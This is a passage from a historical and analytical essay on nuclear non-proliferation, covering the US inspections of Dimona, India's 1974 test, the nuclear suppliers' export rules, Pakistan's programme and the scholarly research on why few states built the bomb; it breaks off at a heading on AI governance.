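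Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that Dimona was a research reactor. American scientists visited in 1961 and 1962, but their second tour lasted only 45 minutes. In April 1963 Kennedy asked for two visits a year. The frequency mattered because plutonium is best for weapons when the fuel spends only a short time in the reactor. Israel could have replaced the fuel every six months, so inspectors who came once a year might miss a whole batch.

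Ben-Gurion replied with long letters about Arab unity and the danger of another Holocaust, and asked for an American security guarantee. Kennedy refused the guarantee because he thought it would damage relations with the Arab states. In June he wrote that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver the letter, so Kennedy sent almost the same text to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol. The National Security Archive (2019), which published the correspondence, reports that Eshkol took more than six weeks to answer. He accepted regular visits in principle but not the twice-yearly schedule, and the Americans visited once a year from 1964 to 1969.

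### What the inspectors saw

Edwin Kintner, an engineer with the Atomic Energy Commission, went on at least two of these visits. The Americans posed as advisers on Israeli science and spent one full day at Dimona each time. Kintner remembered asking to see locked warehouses and getting the key. He counted the fuel elements in the storage pool and climbed down into a waste store with a Geiger counter. His team calculated that the fuel contained enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but found no sign of a plant to extract it.

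In a 1994 telephone interview, Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller told Kintner what later sources had revealed. The Israelis had built a control room with false readings and, before each visit, had bricked over the lifts down to the separation plant. Kintner did not believe it. "I don't think I'm quite that dumb," he said. He was unsure which years he had visited, so his account is better evidence of how the teams worked than of what they saw on any one visit.

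Israel began to produce weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. Inspectors who visited the Dimona reactor that April thought there was a "bare possibility" that it had made about 3 kg of plutonium in the previous fifteen months, but judged that it was most probably being used for research, according to the Atomic Energy Commission (1966). In February 1967 Israeli sources told the American embassy that the country was six to eight weeks from a bomb. Inspectors who visited Dimona that April reported that it had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. About a month later, as war with its Arab neighbours approached, Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices so that it could explode one as a warning if its survival was at stake.

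In 1963 an Atomic Energy Commission official pointed out that visitors without access to the operating records could not rule out military use. Israel also knew when the Americans were coming and spent weeks preparing. The visits probably did some harm, because the visitors' reassuring reports gave officials a reason to doubt better information. In December 1967, months after Israel had assembled its first devices, the State Department's Near East bureau still thought that Israel had no dedicated weapons programme.

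### The understanding of 1969

Israel had promised since the early 1960s that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Shimon Peres, who ran the nuclear project, had improvised the phrase when Kennedy questioned him at the White House. In November 1968 Paul Warnke of the Pentagon asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant. Warnke was negotiating the sale of Phantom jets and wanted Israel to sign the NPT in return. Rabin said a country introduced a weapon only by testing it or announcing it. Warnke said that having the parts was enough. Johnson told Warnke to drop the matter, and the sale went ahead.

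*DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) reproduces the argument that followed inside Nixon's government. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to pressure Israel. Packard warned that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Nixon refused to hold back the jets. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, thought secrecy might be enough, and wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

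Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969, and neither country's archives seem to hold a record of what they agreed. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later papers that Meir promised not to test or announce a bomb and that the White House stopped pressing her. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the treaty, and the White House then ended the visits to Dimona.

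Withholding the jets might have won Israel's signature on the NPT, but by then Israel had the plutonium and the separation plant. Kennedy made his threat at a better time, two years before Israel finished the plant, but he used it to obtain visits rather than to stop the work. Nixon's policy had some merit, because an open Israeli bomb would have made it harder for Egypt, which signed the NPT in 1968, to do without one. But under it the American government could no longer discuss the treaty's most obvious gap honestly, even with Congress.

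### India's peaceful explosion

Canada gave India a research reactor, CIRUS, in the 1950s, and the United States supplied its heavy water. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission approved the sale of ten tons and then eleven more at $28 a pound, and concluded that the second sale was in the interest of American national security. No international inspection system existed when the three governments made these arrangements, so Canada and the United States relied on India's promise to use the reactor and the heavy water for peaceful purposes.

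India said that a peaceful purpose could include an explosion, for example to dig a harbour or reach minerals. The claim had some basis, because the United States had its own programme to develop such uses and the NPT mentions them. But any such device could also be used as a weapon. According to a telegram by the American diplomat Schneider (1974), *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, the United States told India in writing in 1970 that it would not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in explosives of any kind. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave India a similar warning. India never accepted this interpretation and, being outside the NPT, had made no broader promise.

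American intelligence agencies watched India's nuclear program, but not closely. In August 1972 they put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) cites the scholar George Perkovich, who thinks Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations a month later. The agencies' reporting on the subject then declined for the twenty months before the test, because Nixon and Kissinger cared little about it.

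On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device more than a hundred metres under the Rajasthan desert. An American embassy telegram summarised by the Wilson Center attributed the test to gloom at home and a wish to be taken seriously abroad. The next day Kissinger (1974) cabled that it would be "highly unwise to organize a worldwide reaction". He argued that doing so would antagonise India for no benefit and have only a marginal effect on other countries' programmes. In October he went to New Delhi and sent Washington a warm report, which his deputy Scowcroft (1974) passed to the president. Kissinger wrote that the Indians were pleased that the United States recognised India as the leading power in the subcontinent.

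Canada cut off nuclear supplies, and the Soviet Union replaced some of them. The United States continued to fuel Tarapur, an American-built power station near Bombay. An official paper published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised against raising the misuse of the heavy water until India had given new assurances about Tarapur. It also warned that other potential nuclear states were studying the American response.

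Kissinger was right that no protest could undo the test. His claim about other countries was weaker, and he did not act on it for long. By July 1974 he was telling a Senate subcommittee that non-proliferation was at a crucial point, and he soon began to organise the countries that sold nuclear equipment.

### The suppliers agree on a list

Article III of the NPT requires safeguards when members export equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process nuclear material, but it does not specify the equipment. In 1971 a group of supplier states began meeting in Vienna under the Swiss official Claude Zangger to decide what the article covered. In September 1974 they published the trigger list, so called because selling anything on it triggered a requirement for inspection. Buyers also had to promise not to use the goods for explosives and to impose the same conditions if they resold them.

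The Zangger list would have covered a reactor like CIRUS, and it stopped suppliers from competing by offering contracts without inspections. But it left three large gaps. France had not joined the treaty and stayed out of the group, the list covered equipment but not know-how, and in countries outside the treaty, inspectors would still check only what the buyer had imported.

France attended the talks that Kissinger arranged in London from 1975, which began in secret and also included the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, West Germany, Japan and Canada. By 1977 the group had fifteen members, and it became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, Ford (1976) explained that the United States acted because some suppliers were offering looser terms than their competitors to win orders.

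The London guidelines, which the International Atomic Energy Agency published in 1978, added know-how to the list. If a country bought an enrichment or reprocessing plant and then built a copy, the copy would also be subject to inspection. The members also agreed to protect nuclear material from theft and to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The United States had wanted stricter terms, including a rule that buyers accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. France and West Germany opposed this rule because they would have lost sales. The guidelines were not legally binding, and each government decided for itself what restraint meant.

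The guidelines left suppliers a lot of room. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, which was outside the NPT, a complete set of nuclear plants, including enrichment and reprocessing, and it kept the contract despite American protests. In October 1976 President Ford asked all suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology for at least three years. France announced that December that it would sign no new contracts for reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in June 1977. These decisions mattered more than the wording of the guidelines, because France and West Germany were the main sellers.

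### American laws

Congress did not trust presidents to enforce any of this. Senator Stuart Symington, who chaired hearings on proliferation for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1976), and Senator John Glenn each sponsored an amendment that tied American aid to the recipient's nuclear activities. Congress passed a broader law on American nuclear exports in 1978.

| Law | What it did | What it left open |
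|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment, 1976 | Ended most economic and military aid to countries that bought or sold enrichment or reprocessing equipment, unless the buyer accepted inspection of all its nuclear activities | A president could waive it for vital American interests if he had reliable assurances that the country would not build a bomb |
| Glenn amendment, 1977 | Ended aid to countries that bought or sold reprocessing equipment, even under inspection, and to any new state that exploded a nuclear device | Presidents could delay or waive it. It did not apply to India's earlier test |
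| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, 1978 | From 1980, barred sales of reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states that did not open all their nuclear activities to inspection | It bound only American exporters, and a president could override it unless Congress objected |

Tarapur was the main test of the 1978 act. India would not accept full inspection, and in May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license more fuel. President Carter overruled it, arguing that the United States had a contract. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The U.S. Senate's *The Tarapur Nuclear Fuel Export Issue* (1980) contains the hearings, over which Glenn presided. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipment, but both chambers had to object, and the Senate attempt failed by two votes.

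### Pakistan tests the rules

Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme began before India's 1974 test, although it is usually described as a response to it. Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided to seek a bomb in January 1972, weeks after the country lost a war with India and, with it, the territory that became Bangladesh. India's test made the programme more urgent. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who suggests that reports of Bhutto's decision may have helped persuade Gandhi to test.

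Pakistan first tried to get plutonium for weapons by buying a reprocessing plant. France agreed to supply one at Chashma under inspection, although Pakistan had only one power reactor and little civilian use for the plutonium. Kissinger pressed Bhutto to cancel the order in 1976, without success. The United States cut off aid under the Glenn amendment in 1977 and restored it after France, under American pressure and increasingly doubtful about Pakistan's intentions, withdrew in 1978. This was the clearest success of the new policy, and it worked because the plant was large, one company was building it, and the French government could stop it.

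By then Pakistan had another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. From 1976 he ran a centrifuge project at Kahuta, near Islamabad, and his agents bought its parts piece by piece from European companies.

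The trigger list did little to stop Pakistan from buying parts for a centrifuge plant. It covered equipment made especially for enrichment, but a centrifuge plant also needs vacuum valves, strong steel and electrical inverters, which control motor speed and have ordinary industrial uses. Swiss companies sold Pakistan valves and gas-handling equipment that the Swiss government considered legal exports. A British company sold it inverters that the buyers said were for a textile mill. Britain restricted inverters only after a member of parliament raised the sale in 1978, when Pakistan already had a first batch. The supplier countries did not agree on a separate list of such dual-use goods until 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had bought equipment in the same way.

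In April 1979 Carter again stopped most aid to Pakistan, under the Symington amendment, because of Kahuta. In December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto, dismissed the offer as "peanuts". In 1981 Congress exempted Pakistan from the amendment, and President Reagan's administration offered $3.2 billion over six years. By the time the United States cut off aid again in 1990, Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in May 1998.

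The export rules probably delayed Pakistan's bomb program by several years and made it considerably more expensive. They could not have stopped it permanently, because Khan already had the designs and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to learn to make the parts itself. The aid cut-off lasted less than three years, so nobody can tell whether a longer one would have changed Zia's mind.

### Did suppliers apply the rules selectively?

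Critics in India, Pakistan and elsewhere have long argued that the United States and its partners punished the countries they could offend at little risk to themselves. The record of the 1970s largely supports them. By September 1974 the CIA believed that Israel had already made nuclear weapons, yet a year later the State Department would not tell Congress that it was certain of this. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan, then restored it when a war made Pakistan useful. It put the most pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which had joined the NPT but depended on Washington for their defence. Israel refused to join the treaty and still received Phantom jets.

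The Symington and Glenn amendments did not apply retroactively to the separation plant Israel built in the 1960s or to India's 1974 nuclear test, so Presidents Ford and Carter broke no law by continuing aid to both countries. But before those laws existed, Nixon had decided for political reasons not to confront Israel. Enforcing the rules evenly would also have been hard, since it would have meant abandoning Israel, or Pakistan during the Afghan war, over weapons that sanctions might not have stopped. Selective enforcement could still work in particular cases, as when the United States ended South Korea's purchase of a French reprocessing plant despite its leniency towards Israel. Its main harm was to weaken the claim that the rules applied to everyone.

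Developing countries complained that the London suppliers had met in secret and restricted technology that Article IV of the NPT promised to its members. Countries outside the treaty could still buy reactors from most suppliers if they accepted inspections of only those reactors, so joining brought stricter inspection and little advantage in trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group closed this gap in 1992 by requiring any non-nuclear state that bought items on its list to accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India, whose test had led to the group's creation. Pakistan asked for a similar exemption but did not get one.

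## Since the 1990s: What research says about why so few states went nuclear

American threats stopped South Korea and Taiwan, and export rules delayed Pakistan, but most countries that could have built a bomb never faced such pressure. Until the 1990s, few scholars compared the possible reasons why these countries held back. Many academics and officials assumed that a state builds nuclear weapons when a rival threatens it.

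In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan set two other explanations beside security. In one, the bomb serves people inside the state, such as scientists who want a big project or politicians who want votes. In the other, a government builds or renounces the bomb because it thinks a modern, respectable country should. Sagan also criticized how historians had concluded that security was the cause. They often started from a decision to build a bomb and worked backwards to a threat that must have caused it. They also relied on accounts from the leaders responsible, who preferred to say they had acted in the national interest.

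An explanation also has to account for the stage at which states dropped out. By Philipp Bleek's count, most states that held back did so early, before they had built any plant that outsiders could inspect or bomb.

### Threats and allies

The best evidence for the security model is that the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan each built nuclear weapons after a rival did. But Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany also faced nuclear-armed enemies, and none of them built a bomb. Scholars who favour the model usually reply that American protection took the place of a bomb.

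Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs proposed a more precise version in 2014. In their theory, a state needs both a motive and an opportunity to build the bomb. It has a motive if it faces a grave threat that no ally will reliably deal with. It has an opportunity if it is strong enough, or has a strong enough protector, to stop its enemies from attacking before the bomb is ready. A weak state without an ally lacks the opportunity, and a weak state with a reliable ally lacks the motive. The remaining candidates are strong states, and weak ones whose ally protects them from attack but doesn't meet all their security needs. Pakistan in the 1980s fits the second case well, because the United States needed it for the Afghan war but had never promised to defend it against India.

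Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, judged which side a nuclear power would take from its behaviour in international crises since 1945. This is better than inferring an ally's reliability from whether the state it was meant to protect later built a bomb. However, they counted crises up to the end of the year in which that state's nuclear programme ended, so some of their evidence dates from after its government had made its choice.

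Etel Solingen, who compared nine states in East Asia and the Middle East, doubts that alliances explain much. Potter reports her argument that superpower commitments did not lead North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan to renounce the bomb, while Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions without a guarantee from anyone. Monteiro and Debs have a good answer to the first point, at least for Pakistan, since a commitment that does not cover a state's main enemy is not much of a guarantee. Security could still help explain the cases without guarantees. South Africa dismantled its bombs as the war in Angola wound down, and Argentina and Brazil gave up their ambitions as their rivalry eased. But all three countries were also changing their political systems, so their cases do not show whether security was the reason.

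If threats were the main cause, one state's bomb should also push its neighbours to build their own. Potter led a study at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, that asked specialists how thirteen countries would react to shocks such as an Iranian withdrawal from the NPT. The specialists expected little new proliferation in the following ten years and found little evidence that one state's bomb by itself would change most other states' nuclear policies. The specialists on Australia were less confident, because they thought a Japanese bomb could change Australian policy. None of the thirteen has acquired nuclear weapons since. North Korea's tests were a real case of such a shock, and neither South Korea nor Japan has built a bomb in response.

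### Coalitions, leaders and norms

Solingen argues that whether a state seeks the bomb depends on who holds power. In her account, leaders who rely on trade and foreign investment avoid it, while a government that depends on protected industries, the armed forces and nationalist voters has less to lose and may find it useful.

Potter tested the theory on the three countries that inherited Soviet weapons. It fit Ukraine best, where leaders feared economic collapse and separatism in Crimea more than a foreign attack, and knew that keeping the weapons would cost them Western money. In Kazakhstan the link was less direct, and in Belarus he found almost none.

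South Korea is harder for Solingen's theory to explain. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) dates President Park Chung-hee's turn towards the world economy to 1964, yet he began his weapons programme in the early 1970s. An open economy did not stop him from wanting a bomb, although it allowed the United States to threaten to withhold loans and reactors. The theory may therefore better explain why governments with open economies give up weapons programmes under pressure than why they never start them.

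Jacques Hymans puts more weight on individual leaders. He argues that a few see their country as both threatened by a particular enemy and at least that enemy's equal, and that this mixture of fear and pride drives them to seek the bomb. In his view, the NPT looks successful because few leaders have ever wanted nuclear weapons. The theory explains why a country can change course when its leader changes, as Australia did in 1971. It is less helpful for Sweden, where the prime minister at first favoured a bomb and took years to change his mind.

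Maria Rost Rublee, who studied Japan and Egypt among other countries, argues that the NPT changed what officials thought a bomb was worth. Once a government had joined, it set up and funded offices to carry out the treaty, and the people who worked there had reason to defend it. Sagan had similarly argued that the treaty strengthens people inside a country who already oppose the bomb.

Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt tried to date this change. They counted thirty-six states that had ever engaged in nuclear weapons activities, and found that the share of all states doing so fell after 1960. They credited this partly to Ireland's 1961 resolution. They argued that states that became independent later were influenced from the start by the idea that a "good citizen" of the world had no nuclear weapons.

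Decolonisation accounts for some of that fall. The United Nations grew from 99 members in 1960 to 154 in 1980, and few of the new members could have built a bomb even if they had wanted one. If fifteen states had been active in both years, their share would have dropped from 15 to 10 per cent without any change in opinion. Better evidence for the influence of norms is that several older states ended their programmes in the same period, although they also had other reasons to stop. Potter reports that most of the thirteen country studies found little sign that norms alone explained a decision.

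### Threats, sanctions and bargains

The historian Francis Gavin thinks scholars have underrated the role of the United States. He argues that after 1945 American governments made stopping the spread of the bomb a main aim of their strategy, and combined treaties, alliances, arms sales and threats to achieve it. Gene Gerzhoy's work on West Germany develops the part of this argument about threats to abandon an ally. The archives leave little doubt that Washington tried to stop the spread, but they are less conclusive about how well it succeeded, because the United States failed to stop France and then tolerated the nuclear programs of Israel, India and, for a decade, Pakistan.

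Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions worked better than their record suggests, because the threat of them deterred governments that never had to be punished. Governments that did come under sanctions usually carried on. Suppose ten governments are considering a bomb, and eight of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. Those eight expect to be punished and drop the idea. The other two have little to lose, so they go ahead and keep going when the sanctions arrive. Sanctions would then have failed both times they were imposed, although the threat of them stopped eight of the ten governments.

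Miller tested whether the threat of American sanctions kept countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. He used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that after Congress made the threat credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States became much less likely to start a programme. Both his theory and Solingen's predict that later programmes would appear in closed, inward-looking countries, so that pattern alone doesn't show which theory is right. The timing favours Miller, because Solingen's theory gives no particular reason for a change just after the American laws of 1976 to 1978. But India's test and the tighter export rules date from the same few years, so they might also explain the change.

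Governments can also pay a state not to build nuclear weapons. William Spaniel calls such deals "butter-for-bombs" agreements. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post about his model on the blog Duck of Minerva, addresses the objection that a state could take the money and build the bomb anyway.

In a simple example, two states divide something worth 100 a year. The weaker one gets 30 without a bomb and would get 50 with one, but building it would cost 8 a year. If the stronger state offers it 45 a year not to build, the weaker state is better off accepting, since building would leave it with 42. The stronger state keeps 55 instead of 50. Because the payment comes every year, the weaker state always has more to lose than to gain by breaking the deal.

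The bargain works only if the bomb is neither too cheap nor too expensive. If it cost nothing, the weaker state would demand the full 50, and paying would gain the stronger state nothing. If it cost 25 a year, nobody would believe the threat to build. If the bomb would raise the weaker state's share to 90, the stronger one might attack first. The post gives Libya, South Korea and Australia as examples, but South Korea received threats along with offers, so it is hard to tell which worked. The model also assumes that no state can build a bomb in secret.

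### Why later programmes took longer

Hymans found that later nuclear weapons projects failed more often and took longer, although the spread of knowledge should have made technical obstacles matter less. All seven projects he counted that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten begun later succeeded, and those took about seventeen years. If the seven failures had been distributed at random among the seventeen projects, the chance of all seven falling in the later group would have been about 0.6 percent.

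Hymans blames management. The early projects, he argues, mostly belonged to states whose officials let scientists run their own work, while many of the later ones belonged to rulers who interfered, promoted loyal people over competent ones and set rivals against each other. The countries that failed started with a higher average income per head than those that succeeded, so money does not explain the difference. China succeeded because General Nie Rongzhen protected his experts from Mao's politics and finished three years early, just before the Cultural Revolution would have sent them to work on farms.

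Iraq is Hymans's main example of failure. It spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and made no highly enriched uranium. According to CSIS, Iraq had about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium in 1991 and might have been less than a year from a test. Both accounts of the uranium can be true, because Iraq had imported highly enriched fuel from France and the Soviet Union for its research reactors. But Hymans says Iraq made almost no progress in turning this fuel into a bomb. He also thinks Israel's 1981 attack on the Tamuz reactor set off the secret project because it provoked Iraqi scientists into working for Saddam Hussein.

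The early success rate Hymans reports looks perfect partly because he leaves out countries such as Sweden, whose leaders never committed themselves to a bomb. He also gives outside pressure too little credit. He is right that inspections were weak before the 1990s, but France's withdrawal from the Pakistani reprocessing plant in 1978 had nothing to do with Pakistani managers, and it closed the quicker route to a bomb. Bad management best explains why Iraq got so little for its money, but it doesn't explain why many countries never launched a project.

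### Comparing countries with statistics

Case studies can show how one government decided, but not whether its reasons were typical. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) built one of the first large datasets to test which reasons were, covering 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. They divided nuclear proliferation into three stages, exploring, pursuing and acquiring weapons, and estimated a country's chance of moving to the next stage in a given year. Richer countries and those facing military threats were much more likely to proceed, while countries that had a great-power protector or traded heavily were less likely to.

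Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) distinguished between deciding to have a weapons programme and possessing a weapon, and measured whether each country had the uranium, engineers and industry to build one. Security threats and technical ability both made a programme more likely. According to Potter, they found NPT members only slightly less likely to start one, and thought the treaty's effect was offset by the technology it helped to spread. This fits some of the research on civilian nuclear assistance.

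In his own statistical work, also reported by Potter, Bleek found instead that joining the treaty had no effect on whether a state started a weapons programme, but that members were less likely to finish one. This makes sense if inspections and export rules mainly hinder governments that have already begun to buy equipment.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces a list of thirteen studies of the treaty. Six found that it was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. The results conflict partly because there have been only sixteen or seventeen nuclear weapons programmes, so classifying one or two differently can change the result. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, began programmes before ratifying the treaty and continued them afterwards, so a researcher has to decide whether to count these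 as programmes that non-members started or that members ran. Governments also hide when their programmes start and stop.

### Countries that never wanted the bomb sign first

The main difficulty, which better records would not remove, is that governments choose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when states joined between 1968 and 2000. They found that countries joined quickly if they were in safe neighbourhoods or would have found a bomb difficult or expensive to build, and late if they had more to give up.

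In a simplified example, 80 of 100 countries would never build a bomb and the other 20 are tempted to. Half of those 20 will start a programme if nothing stops them. When a treaty opens for signature, 76 of the 80 sign because they give up nothing by doing so, but only 8 of the 20 sign.

| Group | Countries | Programmes if the treaty has no effect | Programmes if it halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
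| Never interested, members | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Tempted, members | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Never interested, outside | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tempted, outside | 12 | 6 | 6 |

If the treaty has no effect, 4 of its 84 members (4.8 per cent) start a programme, compared with 6 of the 16 non-members (37.5 per cent). Membership then seems to cut the risk by 87 per cent, even though it has changed nobody's behaviour. If the treaty halves the risk, the apparent cut is 94 per cent. The two results are so close that it is hard to tell from the raw figures whether the treaty works.

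To measure the treaty's effect, researchers would need to compare only the members and outsiders that were tempted to build nuclear weapons. Suppose 8 members and 12 outsiders were tempted, and half of each group would start a weapons program without the treaty. If the treaty has no effect, 4 members and 6 outsiders start programs. If it works, only 2 members do. But researchers cannot see which countries are tempted, and a tempted government has good reason to hide its interest.

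Countries that joined late add to the distortion, because most studies count each year of a country's history separately. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, after dismantling its bombs, so every year it spent building them counts as weapons work by a non-member.

CSIS describes a third kind of country, in which one government joins the treaty sincerely and a later one regrets it. Iran may be an example, since it joined under the Shah, years before the 1979 revolution. Here the treaty may restrain a government that would never have signed it. Studies can also underestimate the treaty's effect on most members, because some governments probably joined to get nuclear technology or avoid suspicion while keeping a weapons programme in mind, and their programmes make the treaty look weaker overall.

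Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) made the most careful attempt to correct for this. They used what is known about each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were about equally likely to have joined. According to CSIS, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members, nearly six times as high.

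These percentages apply to countries chosen for comparison, some of which already had programmes under way, so they do not show how often an ordinary country starts one. If non-members had started programmes at a rate of 6.65 per cent a year, half of them would have done so within a decade, and far fewer did.

Matching can account for a state's temptation to build a bomb only through things researchers can observe, such as rivals, reactors or money. It may pair a government that secretly wanted a bomb with one that did not. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. By 2000 only India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba remained outside the treaty, which left almost no states to compare with members in later years. Their estimate is good evidence that the treaty had an effect, but the sixfold difference probably overstates its size.

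### How well the proposed causes predict

Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, used three methods to test 31 variables that earlier researchers had found significant. Extreme bounds analysis reruns a model with many combinations of the other variables to check whether a result holds. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Random forests combine many decision trees, which can pick up complicated patterns that ordinary models miss.

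Fewer than half of the 31 variables explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer improved predictions. This is partly because programmes are rare. Someone who predicted every year that no country would start one would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but would miss every programme that did start.

Solingen and Malnight largely accept Bell's verdict on the statistical studies, but they deny that it discredits the theories. They note his own point that a weak correlation does not prove a factor has no effect. Some of the measures also represented the theories poorly. Researchers often tested Solingen's theory with a country's ratio of trade to national income, but Park adopted an export strategy when South Korea traded very little. Military threats also affect policy only through leaders' perceptions of them. This defence is fair, but if a ruling coalition can be measured only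 by studying each country closely, the person judging it will usually already know the outcome.

Most of these models also assume that the causes worked the same way in 1950 as in 2000. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, questions this because nuclear technology has become easier to get, the Cold War has ended and the Non-Proliferation Treaty now exists. He therefore trains his models on successive parts of the period rather than all of it at once. An ally's promise of protection or an American threat might have mattered a great deal in 1976 and very little in 1955, and an average over the whole period would hide that difference.

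### How much each cause contributed

Researchers cannot tell from the statistics how much each cause contributed, so any estimate has to rest mainly on the stage at which countries stopped and on what their documents show. Lack of strong demand was probably the largest cause. Most countries that had the means never launched a programme, and for many of them there is no record of a threat or an offer that changed their minds.

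Alliances helped keep demand for nuclear weapons low in Japan, Italy and West Germany. They worked less reliably than the theory suggests, since nearly half of the countries under American protection explored or pursued a bomb at some point. Domestic politics decided the outcome in Sweden and Switzerland. In the broader sense Solingen gives the term, domestic politics also made some governments easier to pressure.

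The evidence is clearest for American coercion, but coercion also has the fewest proven successes. Sweden, Switzerland, West Germany, Italy, Yugoslavia, Egypt, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all considered a bomb, and American threats clearly decided the matter only in South Korea and Taiwan. If both had armed, twelve states instead of ten would have acquired the bomb. Reaching fifteen, Kennedy's lowest figure, would have taken three more, such as Japan, West Germany and Sweden. That is possible, especially since a South Korean or Taiwanese bomb would have alarmed Japan, but several governments would have had to overcome their reluctance. If Miller is right about sanctions, coercion also stopped governments that never started a weapons program because they feared punishment, and nobody can count those.

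The treaty probably did more to stop programmes than to prevent them from starting. CSIS points out that no country has produced a bomb while under the treaty's full inspections. This slightly overstates its record, because American intelligence estimated in the 1990s that North Korea, then a member, already had enough plutonium for one or two weapons. Inspectors also largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. But inspections revealed much about the Iranian and North Korean programmes, and other governments used the information to impose sanctions. Lawrence Scheinman, whom Potter quotes, concluded before the treaty's extension in 1995 that almost every decision to renounce the bomb had an explanation other than the treaty, but that its collapse would make restraint harder.

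Difficulty and mismanagement matter mainly at the last stage. They help explain why Iraq and Libya failed and why Pakistan and North Korea took so long, and these delays gave other causes time to take effect.

The relative importance of these causes could change. Sukin and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Evolving Global Landscape of Nuclear Security*, observe that domestic politics increasingly shapes nuclear decisions in both democracies and dictatorships, and now creates pressure to acquire weapons. Most South Korean voters, for example, favour a national bomb, whereas Swedish voters helped to stop their country from building one. If more governments also turn away from open trade, Solingen's theory would predict weaker restraint, and the sanctions Miller describes would threaten fewer countries.

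### What scientists and public education can claim

No study isolates the effect of scientists or campaigners on the number of nuclear states. Neither Szilard's secrecy nor the plan for international ownership stopped the next country from building a bomb. Any larger effect came indirectly, through voters, officials or treaties, and the evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others.

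Sweden is the best-documented case of a campaign influencing nuclear policy through voters, but the campaign was one of several causes. The armed forces' worries about money also weighed against building a bomb. In West Germany, the Göttingen scientists strengthened public opposition but did not change the government's immediate policy.

Public alarm about fallout may also have limited the spread of nuclear weapons through the test ban. It helped to put a ban on the agenda, but no country is known to have given up a weapons programme because of the 1963 treaty.

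Scientists also advised governments directly. The physicist Wu Ta-you argued against the first version of Taiwan's plan, which Chiang Kai-shek then dropped. The clearest example is Stanislav Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist who became the leader of newly independent Belarus in 1991. Potter attributes Shushkevich's lack of interest in keeping Soviet weapons to his training and his belief that the weapons were immoral and unnecessary. He did not need foreign money to persuade him to give them up, though Belarus would have found it very hard to maintain them anyway.

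The longest causal explanation involves the norm against nuclear weapons. Scientists and campaigners taught the public what the weapons do, which made them less respectable and made a treaty against their spread easier to sign and defend. Tannenwald's work supports the first part of this explanation, and Rublee's the last. Few documents connect the two parts, because the officials who negotiated the NPT wrote mostly about West Germany, India and China. Way and Sasikumar could also explain a good deal about when countries joined the NPT without referring to norms.

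Scientists also promoted nuclear weapons programmes. Szilard helped to start the American programme by warning Roosevelt about a German one. Swedish defence researchers kept open their country's option to build a bomb for two decades, and Abdul Qadeer Khan brought centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Hymans finds that a weapons project succeeds when its scientists are committed and free to run their own work, as they were in India. Scientists who refuse to take part, as the Göttingen eighteen did, could therefore in principle cripple a programme, but West Germany never started one.

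## Since 2015: How the nuclear case is used in AI governance

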